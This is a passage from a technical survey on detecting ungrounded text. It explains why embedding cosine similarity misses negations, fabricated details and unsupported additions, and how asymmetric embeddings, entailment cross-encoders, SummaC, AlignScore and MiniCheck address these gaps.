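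So good encoders register reversals. In the balanced data, a reversal moved the vector further than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. In the natural pairs, it moved the vector less in all 180 comparisons, because the restatements changed many more words. These figures are rough because each combination of task, wording and meaning had only 10 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

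The confound can also inflate the cosine's score. Kersting and colleagues tested the cosine on sentences from US federal regulations, where it separated grounded from ungrounded rewrites with an AUROC of 0.919. The language model that wrote the grounded versions was told to change the wording only slightly, while the ungrounded versions contradicted or "radically" distorted the original. Kersting and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may be easy to detect and that they inflate the baselines' results.

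### Fabricated biographies

Invented details pose a different problem from reversals, because a fabricated text can stay on topic throughout. Li and Shi (2026) encountered this problem in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* while building NameRank, a measure of how widely language models recognize a person or piece of software. They asked 36 models about 4,685 such subjects, giving the name and a short description of each, such as a professor's university and field. A language model then compared each answer with a reference text to decide whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact not already in the question.

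Li and Shi also computed the embedding cosine between each answer and its reference. It averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that passed and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed and were not refusals. They think the two distributions overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still discusses computer science, often the right subfield, so its embedding is close to that of the reference.

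The two groups don't correspond exactly to grounded and ungrounded text. An answer with one correct fact passed even if other statements in it were wrong, and the answers that failed include vague ones as well as fabricated ones. Some of the overlap may come from these loose labels. But the high cosines of wholly fabricated biographies are a real error, and they matter for grounding because people and systems usually write about the topic they were asked about.

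### Information that the cosine does not use

A sentence embedding may contain the relevant information even when its cosine fails to reflect it. The cosine adds up the products of corresponding components and weights them all equally, so a large overlap in topic can outweigh a small difference in polarity.

Nastase and Merlo make a version of this argument for BERT and three related models, none trained for sentence similarity. They represented each sentence mainly by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of its special marker token. In two of the models, these two vectors were almost at right angles but performed about equally well on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In a third, they were close together but performed differently. They also trained a network to recover phrase structure from one kind of vector and found that it could often do so from the other. They conclude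 that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions that the cosine does not reflect. This is indirect evidence about grounding, because they compared two representations of the same sentence rather than of different sentences.

Adeola tested pairs of sentences, using the captions that Bowman and colleagues collected. A simple classifier received the premise's vector u, the hypothesis's vector v, and |u − v|, the absolute difference at each position. It assigned the correct one of the three entailment labels 71% of the time, and told entailment from contradiction 87% of the time. Unlike a cosine, this classifier can learn which dimensions matter and treat the two texts differently. But 71% is only four points above what Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reached on the same dataset in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Their classifier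 scored 67% without seeing the premise, because the wording of the hypotheses gives away many of the labels.

The clearest evidence comes from encoders that match text to images, such as the widely used CLIP. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to search photographs for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog". The two types of query ranked the photographs almost identically. For the negative query, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time. Yet the difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" pointed in a fairly consistent direction across objects, and that difference alone ranked photographs correctly 70% of the time. Amplifying the part of the query vector that the object's name could not account for raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to 66%.

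Amplifying the corresponding part of the vector did not help with "neither A nor B" queries, because that part favoured photographs that contained the objects. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on negation still ranked "no X" queries correctly at most 19% of the time. Scoring the object alone as a probability p and then using 1 − p was correct 89% of the time. This method needs the negation as a separate instruction, which is easy to extract from a short search query but harder to extract from a paragraph of source text.

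### Training embeddings to notice contradictions

The obvious fix is to add the missing training pairs as hard negatives, which are negatives that resemble the anchor. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, took theirs from entailment datasets. For each premise, they used a sentence it entails as the positive and a sentence that contradicts it as the hard negative. Adding the contradictions raised the correlation with human similarity ratings on STSB's development set from 84.9 to 86.2, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

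This is a modest gain on a test of similarity, and the hard negatives were not especially difficult to distinguish from their premises. People who write a false caption for a photograph often describe a different scene instead of changing one word. In the encoder that Adeola started from, contradictory captions had an average cosine of 0.30 with their premises, compared with 0.99 for texts with one altered fact. SimCSE also left out neutral sentences, so it had no hard negatives resembling unsupported additions.

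*This is not correct!* used closer negatives. It trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased pairs, plus some rated translations, to produce NegMPNet. The table shows NegMPNet's sensitivity to errors in the damaged translations, on a scale where a completely unrelated translation scores about 1.

| Error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
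| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Content added | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Training on negations also made the encoder more sensitive to antonyms, but hardly more sensitive to numbers or additions, and it made the encoder less sensitive to names. It also lowered the average retrieval score from 43.1 to 36.1, and the score on SciFact, where the task is to find abstracts relevant to scientific claims, from 65.6 to 30.8. A grounding system that used NegMPNet would probably need a second encoder to find the passages.

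Cao avoids this cost by leaving the encoder unchanged and reweighting its dimensions. Take a training sentence T with a paraphrase P and a negation N. Each dimension k contributes some amount to cos(T, P) and some amount to cos(T, N), and v_k is the first amount minus the second. A dimension with a high average v_k helps to rank the paraphrase above the negation. After dividing these averages by the largest one, Cao gives each dimension the weight

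w_k = exp(a·v̄_k) / Σ exp(a·v̄_i)

where v̄_k is the rescaled average, the sum runs over all dimensions, and a controls how strongly the weights favour the useful ones. The system applies the weights when negation matters and keeps the original vectors for search.

On STSB, the weights raised accuracy at choosing the paraphrase over the negation from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. Weights learned on STSB improved accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2 points. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it from 59% to 74%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 75%. This suggests that encoders contain information about negation that the ordinary cosine underuses. But the weights don't transfer well between types of negation, and Cao didn't test them on numbers, names or unsupported additions.

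Adeola's repair covers the widest range of errors, including changed names, numbers and quantifiers, and reversed causes. Adeola trained an encoder with the InfoNCE loss on 66,610 texts, using a faithful rewrite of each text as the positive and a near-copy with one false fact as a hard negative. After training, the faithful rewrite scored higher than the near-copy in 29.37% of test cases, up from 0.42%. The gap between their scores shifted in the rewrite's favor in 98.5% of cases, but the near-copy still scored higher in most.

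The new encoder was also worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its source–summary cosine and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Adeola attributes this to training the encoder to score two texts as similar when they contain exactly the same facts, F(T₁) = F(T₂), whereas a source T₁ entails a sentence T₂ whenever F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁). A good summary leaves out most of its source, so an encoder trained to penalize missing facts will give it a low score.

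## What no cut-off on a similarity score can separate

Better training changes where an encoder places each text, but it doesn't remove the limits of the score that compares two vectors. Some grounded and ungrounded pairs get the same cosine from every possible encoder. For others, the geometry or the pooling keeps the two cosines close.

### Support has a direction

"The drug reduced headaches in adults" supports "The drug reduced headaches", but the shorter sentence does not support the longer one because it doesn't specify adults. A symmetric score, for which s(x, y) = s(y, x), has the same value whichever sentence is the source and whichever is being checked. Suppose that value is 0.93. A detector with a cut-off of 0.90 accepts both pairs, including the one where "in adults" is unsupported. With a cut-off of 0.95, it rejects both, including the one that is grounded. On a test set made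 up of such pairs, each included in both directions, the grounded and ungrounded pairs have the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This applies to Jaccard, token F1, the F1 form of BERTScore and the embedding cosine. In *AWE*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the same objection to symmetric distances between a premise and a hypothesis. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) expected such distances to cause "systematic model error" in any task where the relation holds in only one direction.

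The argument matters only if both directions occur in practice. A summary sentence rarely contains everything in a long article plus something more, but an answer can easily contain everything in a one-sentence source and add to it. The argument also doesn't apply to contradictions. Contradiction is symmetric (if x rules out y, then y rules out x), so a symmetric score could in principle detect every contradiction.

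The argument does not apply to directional overlap. Unigram precision is 4/4 = 1.00 when the longer drug sentence is the source and 4/6 = 0.67 when the shorter one is, so a cut-off of 0.8 classifies both correctly. But precision still misses harmful deletions, including those that make a negative statement stronger. "No patients with migraine improved" does not support "No patients improved", yet the pair scores 3/3 = 1.00 and is accepted. The reverse pair is grounded, but it scores 3/5 = 0.60 and is rejected. Precision also still accepts the swapped drug findings.

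### Two short angles make a short angle

Contradictions run into a different limit, which is specific to the cosine. Suppose a source and a supported sentence have a cosine of 0.90, and that sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.95. The second figure is not extreme, since the negated sentences of Blagec and colleagues averaged 0.97 with one encoder. The two cosines put a floor under the cosine between the source and the negation:

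1. The angle between the source and the supported sentence is 25.8°, because cos 25.8° = 0.90. The angle between the supported sentence and its negation is 18.2°.
2. On a sphere, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The angle between the source and the negation is therefore at most 25.8° + 18.2° = 44.0°.
3. The cosine falls as the angle grows, so the source and the negation have a cosine of at least cos 44.0° = 0.72.

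Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the general form. If the two known cosines are a and b, the third is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here the lowest possible value is 0.855 − 0.136 = 0.719. Changing the minus sign before the root to a plus gives the highest possible value, 0.991. The usual "cosine distance", 1 − cosine, can't replace the angle in this derivation because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Adding the two distances, 0.10 and 0.05, would give a lowest value of 0.85, which is too high.

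| Source and supported sentence | Supported sentence and negation | Source and negation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.44 to 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 to 1.00 |

In the second row, the detector accepts the negation at any cut-off of 0.71 or lower. A cut-off of 0.80 separates the two sentences only if the negation falls near the bottom of its range, which requires negation to move the vector almost directly away from the source. If negation moves the vector at right angles to the difference between the source and the supported sentence, the cosine is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The gap between the two sentences' scores is then 0.045, and harmless rewording can change the cosine by much more than that.

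The floor drops to zero once the two angles add up to 90°, as they do when both cosines are 0.71. The cosine between a single sentence and a long article may well be lower than that, so the argument is most relevant to short sources and lightly edited sentences.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) faced the same geometric problem in *SparseCL*, where they wanted to retrieve passages that contradict a query. An encoder could be trained to place contradictory passages close together, but two paraphrases contradict the same passage, so placing both near it also places them near each other. If each has a cosine of 0.95 with that passage, their cosine with each other is at least 0.805. When they trained the encoder BGE this way on altered passages from the MSMARCO search dataset, its retrieval score fell from 0.600 to 0.564, where 1 is perfect.

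They did much better by adding a second score, Hoyer sparsity, which is high when two vectors differ in only a few dimensions. For vectors h₁ and h₂ with d dimensions, it is

(√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where the numerator of the inner fraction adds up the absolute differences and the denominator is the ordinary distance. Before training, the median was 0.21 for random pairs, paraphrases and contradictions alike. After training on a second dataset, HotpotQA, it was 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.63 for contradictions. Adding this score to BGE's ordinary cosine raised retrieval on MSMARCO to 0.909.

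Hoyer sparsity is also symmetric, so the triangle inequality limits cosines but not symmetric scores in general. But these contradictions were fairly blatant. One described ice hockey as a non-contact sport that teams play on grass with their feet. The result may not carry over to sentences with a single wrong number, and no symmetric score can solve the problem of the two drug sentences.

### Small additions barely turn the vector

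Suppose that pooling adds up the vectors contributed by a sentence's parts. The supported part contributes a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the source, and an unsupported clause contributes a vector of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The whole vector has length √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044, and its cosine with the source is 1/1.044 = 0.96. If every token contributes equally, this corresponds to 20 supported tokens followed by 6 invented ones, so a sentence that is nearly a quarter unsupported scores only 0.04 below a fully supported one.

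Omissions can lower the score far more. Suppose a source has five facts, represented by vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. A sentence that repeats one of them has a cosine of 1/√5 = 0.45 with the source. A sentence that repeats four and invents a fifth has a cosine of 4/5 = 0.80. The grounded sentence scores lower because it leaves out four of the source's facts.

Adeola found a pair of news summaries in which the less consistent one scored higher. The encoder trained to match facts exactly gave a cosine of 0.45 to a football summary that experts rated 5 out of 5 for consistency, and 0.89 to another that they rated 2 out of 5. The second named the right players and stadium but made false claims about one player and drugs. The original encoder ranked the two correctly, at 0.91 and 0.41. Adeola picked these examples because the encoders disagreed, so the pair doesn't show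 how often this happens.

This simplified model of pooling ignores how an added clause changes the other tokens' vectors, and it doesn't apply to last-token pooling. Added clauses are also rarely at right angles to the source, since they usually concern the same topic. If the clause in the first example had a cosine of 0.5 with the supported part, the total would be 0.98 instead of 0.96.

### What depends on the encoder

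Of these results, only the symmetry result guarantees errors without measuring an encoder. It requires only that the score is symmetric and that the detector is given pairs in both directions. The triangle inequality holds for any three vectors, but the cosine of 0.95 between a sentence and its negation is an observation about current encoders. A developer could build an encoder that places the two far apart, and training on negated sentences does increase the distance. The dilution figures are exact for vectors that add up as described, but only experiments can show how closely a given encoder follows that model.

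### Embeddings that represent direction

One reply is to keep separate embeddings but compare them with an asymmetric score. In the order embeddings of Vendrov and colleagues, all coordinates are zero or positive, and a text x entails a text y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as the corresponding coordinate of y. The penalty for violating this is

E(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)²

Suppose "The drug reduced headaches in adults" is represented as (1, 1) and "The drug reduced headaches" as (1, 0). The penalty is 0 when the longer sentence is the source and 1 when the shorter one is. On the caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, this model classified 88.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for a version that used the cosine instead.

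Order embeddings have no natural way to represent contradiction. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) points out that taking the larger of two vectors' values in each coordinate gives the point where they meet in the order. That point always exists, so the space always contains a possible position for a text that entails both a sentence and its negation. This matters little if a detector only has to decide whether a source supports a sentence.

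Box embeddings can represent both relations. Each text is a box in many dimensions, and a source entails a sentence if the source's box lies inside the sentence's box. The score is the volume of their overlap divided by the volume of the source's box, so it is 1 for full containment and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that volumes shrink towards zero in high dimensions. For example, a box with sides of 0.9 in 300 dimensions has a volume of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Developers therefore train with smoothed boundaries.

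*PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used boxes to find more specific versions of an instruction, such as "writing an adventure story" for "writing a story". Boxes succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary vectors. This tests direction, but on instructions rather than on claims and sources.

GaussCSE, by Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, is the closest of these methods to the encoders in current use. It turns BERT's vector for a sentence into a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance in each dimension. The score of a hypothesis h against a premise p is

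sim(h‖p) = 1 / (1 + KL(h‖p))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly p's distribution approximates h's. It changes when h and p trade places. Take two one-dimensional distributions with the same mean, where the premise has a standard deviation of 2 and the hypothesis has one of 1. The score is 0.76 in the correct direction and 0.55 in the other. Training therefore tries to give the more specific sentence the wider distribution.

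Yoda and colleagues trained on entailed pairs as positives, with contradictions and reversed entailed pairs as negatives. They then ran two tests on three entailment datasets. One was to decide whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, and the other was to decide which of two sentences entailed the other. The table gives average accuracy with BERT-base.

| Method | Entailed or not | Which entails which |
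|---|---|---|
| GaussCSE, no reversed pairs or contradictions | 69.4% | 62.0% |
| GaussCSE with contradictions | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| GaussCSE with reversed pairs | 67.8% | 92.7% |
| GaussCSE with both | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| SimCSE, using the cosine | 79.8% | Always a tie |
| Choosing the longer sentence | Not applicable | 81.5% |

An asymmetric formula is not enough, since GaussCSE trained without reversed pairs did worse than a rule that picks the longer sentence. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that an asymmetric quantity measures whether one meaning includes another. When trained with reversed pairs, GaussCSE learned more than length, reaching 86% on SICK, the dataset where length helped least, compared with 69% for the length rule.

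The first column matters more for grounding, because the direction test used only pairs in which one sentence was known to entail the other, whereas a detector has to determine whether a sentence has any support. On that question, GaussCSE was about a point worse than SimCSE's cosine. The nine-point gain from order embeddings is more encouraging, but Vendrov and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch for that one task. On the same caption data, GaussCSE gained less than two points over SimCSE.

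### Classifiers on both vectors

Another reply is to replace the fixed score with a classifier trained on the source's vector u and the sentence's vector v. Whether this captures the direction of entailment depends on the classifier's inputs. In *Composition of Sentence Embeddings*, Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) point out that two popular inputs, the absolute differences |u − v| and the products of corresponding components, are symmetric. A classifier that receives only these gives the same output when u and v are swapped.

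Many systems also pass u and v themselves to the classifier, but a linear classifier adds them as separate terms, w₁·u + w₂·v. Swapping the texts leaves the symmetric terms unchanged and changes the score by (w₁ − w₂)·(u − v). This difference compares a fixed property of each text, such as how specific it sounds, and doesn't depend on how the two texts relate. The classifier could learn that longer texts tend to entail shorter ones, but not that "It just rained" entails "The ground is wet" because rain wets the ground.

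Adeola's classifier was linear in this way and assigned the correct entailment label 71% of the time. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, reached only 67% on the same vectors. Sileo and colleagues added products of different components, such as u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, which change sign when the two texts are swapped. They also tried shifting one vector before taking the difference. Training the encoder and classifier together, they raised accuracy on entailment data from 84.2% to at most 84.8%. Standard entailment datasets may contain too few pairs in which the order of the texts matters for these changes to help much.

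In *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) multiply the source vector u by a matrix S and the sentence vector v by a matrix T before comparing them. In the simplest version, the score is half the squared distance between Su and Tv. They prove that this version cannot favour either direction if S = T, because the distance is then the same both ways. In experiments with a more flexible distance, using separate matrices consistently improved the choice of direction on word, sentence and ontology data.

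All of these methods compress the source into a vector before the sentence is available. A classifier that processes both texts together can compare their words directly.

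## How an entailment classifier judges a sentence against a document

Most entailment classifiers are cross-encoders, networks that take the source and the generated sentence as a single input. BERT, used this way, computes no independent vector for either text, which *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes as a large disadvantage, since a search system then has no vectors to store. For checking grounding, joint input is mostly an advantage because the network can use the sentence to find the relevant words in the source.

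### One pair through a cross-encoder

Take the source "The drug reduced headaches but did not reduce nausea" and the sentence in which the two findings trade places. In the design of Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, the classifier handles the pair in five steps:

1. Join the texts into one sequence of tokens, with a special classification token at the start and a separator token between the source and the sentence.
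2. Give every token a vector that adds up three learned parts: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text it belongs to.
3. Pass the vectors through 12 or 24 layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, in both texts.
4. Multiply the classification token's final vector by a learned matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each of the three labels.
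5. Turn the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

Suppose the logits for the swapped drug sentence are −1.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 3.0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 0.37, 1.65 and 20.09, which add up to 22.10, so the probabilities are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91.

The classifier can register the swap in the third step. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√d), where q_i and k_j are learned transformations of the two tokens' vectors and d is their length. In the early layers, "headaches" in the source can pick up information from "reduced", and "headaches" in the sentence can pick it up from "did not reduce". In a later layer, the two occurrences of "headaches" can give each other a high weight, which combines the information about the conflicting verbs. An added qualifier such as "in children"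 has no counterpart in the source, and the network can learn to raise the neutral logit in response. Unlike BERTScore's fixed cosine, this comparison is learned, and its result can change when the source and the sentence trade places.

In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) measured early on how much accuracy improves when a network processes the premise and hypothesis jointly. They used an older type of network on SNLI, the caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues, who had encoded the two captions separately and reached 77.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 80.9% when the network began the hypothesis in the state it had reached after processing the premise, and 83.5% with attention from each word of the hypothesis to the words of the premise. Joint processing doesn't account for all of the gain over 77.6%, because the two groups also used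 different word vectors.

In one example from Rocktäschel and colleagues, the premise mentions a pink coat and a yellow toy, and the hypothesis gives the wrong colour, blue. The network gave a high attention weight to "pink" and little to "yellow". This is suggestive, but they warn against reading too much into attention weights, since the network can also classify the pair through a path that bypasses them.

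### What the labels add

Joint attention makes these comparisons possible, but the network learns which ones to make from its training pairs and their labels, because training adjusts it to reduce −log P(correct label). *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022), for example, uses a cross-encoder as a similarity metric. A cross-encoder trained on human similarity ratings will be about as lenient towards wrong details as the raters were. Likewise, BERT did poorly on PAWS until its training data included sentences with swapped words.

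SNLI's premises are photo captions averaging 14 tokens. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs collected by a similar procedure from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. These pairs involve belief, tense and other matters that are rare in captions. But only 1.2% of MNLI's hypotheses differ from their premises by a single added, replaced or moved word, so the corpus gives a classifier few examples of the small edits that defeat similarity metrics.

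In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people extract statements from Wikipedia and alter them, for instance by negating them, replacing a name or making them more specific. Annotators labelled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The annotators were told to be strict, so "Shakira is Canadian" counts as lacking information even if the evidence calls her a Colombian singer, because people can have two citizenships.

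FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for claims they lacked enough information to judge, so developers have to choose text to pair with those claims. Thorne and colleagues tried a sentence from the most similar page and a random sentence from Wikipedia. A network can often tell from the topic alone that a random sentence is unrelated to the claim, so such pairs are poor training for judging a sentence that the source supports except for two words.

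In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected harder examples by having people try to fool a classifier. Each person received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and saw the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gave the right label, they tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled it. One passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. Someone wrote that melee weapons "are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the classifier wrongly labelled this as entailment. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger classifier on the new data. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, known as ANLI.

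### Minimally edited evidence

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) presents VitaminC, a dataset that keeps the claim fixed and changes the source. The changes are Wikipedia edits that altered a fact. For each edit, annotators wrote, where possible, one claim that only the old version supports and one that only the new version supports.

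One edit to a sentence updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million and its share of the company's sales from 66.8% to 65.4%. One claim is that the Prius sold fewer than 5 million units and made up over 65.5% of the company's sales. The old sentence supports this claim and the new one refutes it, but the claim's word overlap with each is nearly the same. Annotators avoided copying exact figures and phrases so that overlap would not reveal the label. The claim's wording alone can't reveal it either, because the same claim appears with both labels. To label the claim correctly against both sentences, a classifier has to use the figures that changed.

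Schuster and colleagues tested this by pairing FEVER claims with evidence edited to call for a different verdict. A version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, changed its verdict in 56% of cases after training on FEVER alone and in 86% after training on both FEVER and VitaminC. Adding VitaminC lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by less than one point. Part of the gain may come from having seen similar edits in training, since VitaminC's training data include edits made by the same procedure. The improvement was smaller, from 62% to 69%, on claims that other teams had written to break FEVER-trained models.

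Training a classifier on one kind of small edit doesn't necessarily help it with another. Schuster and colleagues also trained ALBERT on PAWS and had it distinguish factual edits from stylistic ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, about the same as the 0.71 from measuring how much text had changed. Training on VitaminC's edits raised it to 0.92.

### Choosing which probability to use

A detector has to turn the three probabilities into one score. It usually flags a sentence when P(entailment) is low. It can instead flag a sentence when P(contradiction) is high, but this leaves out the neutral cases. The probabilities below for the three drug sentences are invented, and both scores use a cut-off of 0.5.

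| Sentence | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) | Low entailment | High contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Findings swapped | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | Flagged | Flagged |
| "In children" added | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 | Flagged | Accepted |

The classifier judged the addition correctly, but using only P(contradiction) discards that judgement. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 would catch the addition, but it would also flag any faithful sentence the classifier was slightly unsure about. In RAGTruth's question-answering data, baseless text far outnumbers conflicting text, so a detector that used P(contradiction) would target only a small minority of the errors.

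P(contradiction) is more suitable when the source is known to be incomplete and additions are acceptable, as with the short reference answers that caused many false alarms for Valjakka and colleagues. For grounding, it can at most supplement P(entailment). Laban and colleagues found that P(entailment) alone worked well with every classifier they tried, and that adding P(contradiction) helped slightly with some.

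### SummaC's matrix of sentence pairs

News articles are much longer than the premises in most entailment data. The test articles that Laban and colleagues used to measure speed averaged 33 sentences, while an MNLI premise is a single sentence of about 22 words. Many classifiers also accept at most 512 tokens, so the end of a long article may not reach them. In pilot experiments, Laban and colleagues found that classifiers trained on sentence pairs failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

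SummaC therefore compares sentences with sentences. For source sentences D₁ to D_M and summary sentences S₁ to S_N, it computes a matrix in which E_ij is the probability that D_i entails S_j. The simpler version of SummaC then takes the maximum of each column and averages the results:

score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

This is the full matrix for the example with four source sentences and three summary sentences.

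| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D₂ | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D₃ | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| D₄ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The maximum depends on a single entry, so one mistake by the classifier can decide the result. The risk grows with the length of the source. If each irrelevant source sentence has a 1% chance of wrongly receiving a high entailment probability, and the mistakes are independent, an unsupported sentence compared with 50 source sentences has a 39% chance of at least one false match.

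SummaC's other version uses the whole column, sorting the entries into bins and counting the entries in each. With five bins of width 0.2, the counts for S₁ are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A small learned layer weights the bins and turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the system averages these scores over the summary. The actual system has 50 bins. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, including some that a program had made inconsistent by applying rules such as negating a sentence.

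In the paper's 2022 journal version, this learned aggregation reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across the benchmark's six datasets of news summaries, compared with 72.1% for the maximum. The learned aggregation scored five points above the best earlier method, but it used a separate cut-off for each dataset, chosen on validation data.

The classifier's training data mattered more than the method of aggregating the matrix. With classifiers the size of BERT-large, learned aggregation reached 62.4% after training on SNLI, 73.0% on MNLI, and 74.4% on MNLI and VitaminC together. An older network trained on SNLI reached only 56.4%. It also used attention between the two texts but had no BERT-style pretraining.

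### Evidence spread over two sentences

The maximum has another weakness, which a perfect classifier would not remove. Take this invented source:

- D₁: The trial enrolled 400 adults with migraine.
- D₂: Half of the participants received the drug.
- D₃: The drug did not reduce nausea.

The summary has three sentences: "The trial enrolled 400 adults" (S₁), "Two hundred adults received the drug" (S₂) and "The drug reduced nausea" (S₃). Plausible entailment probabilities would be:

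| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D₂ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| D₃ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

S₂ is grounded in D₁ and D₂ together, because half of 400 is 200. But D₁ contains nothing about who received the drug and D₂ does not give the number of participants, so the classifier correctly rejects each pair. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags S₂ along with the false S₃, and the whole summary scores 0.38. The counts in the learned version don't solve this, because they record how strongly each source sentence supports S₂ on its own.

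Larger pieces of the source can help. Laban and colleagues tried several sizes while keeping the summary split into sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy on their benchmark.

| Piece of source | MNLI classifier, maximum | MNLI and VitaminC classifier, maximum | MNLI and VitaminC classifier, learned aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% | Not tested |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
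| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting the document made a difference of up to 14 points with the MNLI classifier. With the classifier also trained on VitaminC, the whole document worked slightly better than single sentences under the maximum rule. The trouble with long sources therefore depends on the classifier's training as well as the sources' length. Two-sentence pieces did slightly better than single sentences in every column, but the pieces do not overlap. D₁ and D₂ go into one piece and D₃ and D₄ into the next, so the evidence would still be split if the number of participants were in D₂ and the share who received the drug were in D₃.

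### Checkers for longer passages

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, uses larger pieces of the source and a classifier trained to handle them. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text to be checked into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores. This is SummaC's simpler rule applied to larger pieces, so AlignScore can combine facts within a chunk but not across chunks.

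AlignScore's training data cover seven tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Its developers converted every example into a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the task, the label is a yes or no, one of three classes or a number from 0 to 1. When the model checks a sentence, the score can be the probability of the "aligned" class, which serves as P(entailment). The variety of tasks probably helps the model handle unfamiliar kinds of text. But paraphrase and similarity labels don't measure whether one text supports another, so some of the training may lead the model to give higher scores to sentences that only resemble the document.

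*MiniCheck* (2024) instead trains its classifier on examples that require combining facts. In one case it describes, an expert in an interview accepts that airlines can't control the weather but does not accept labour problems as an excuse. In the generated sentence, airlines blame both and experts disagree. The interview supports three of the sentence's four claims. The unsupported claim, that experts reject the weather excuse, is easy to miss because the other three are right.

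The researchers produced one part of their training data as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts, each a single piece of information.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Two hundred adults received the drug", these could be D₁ and D₂ above.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The passage and the claim form a supported example.
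4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that what remains does not establish the fact, the new passage and the claim form an unsupported example.
5. The researchers merge different subsets of the facts into shorter claims and pair these with the same passages. A claim that avoids the missing fact is still supported.

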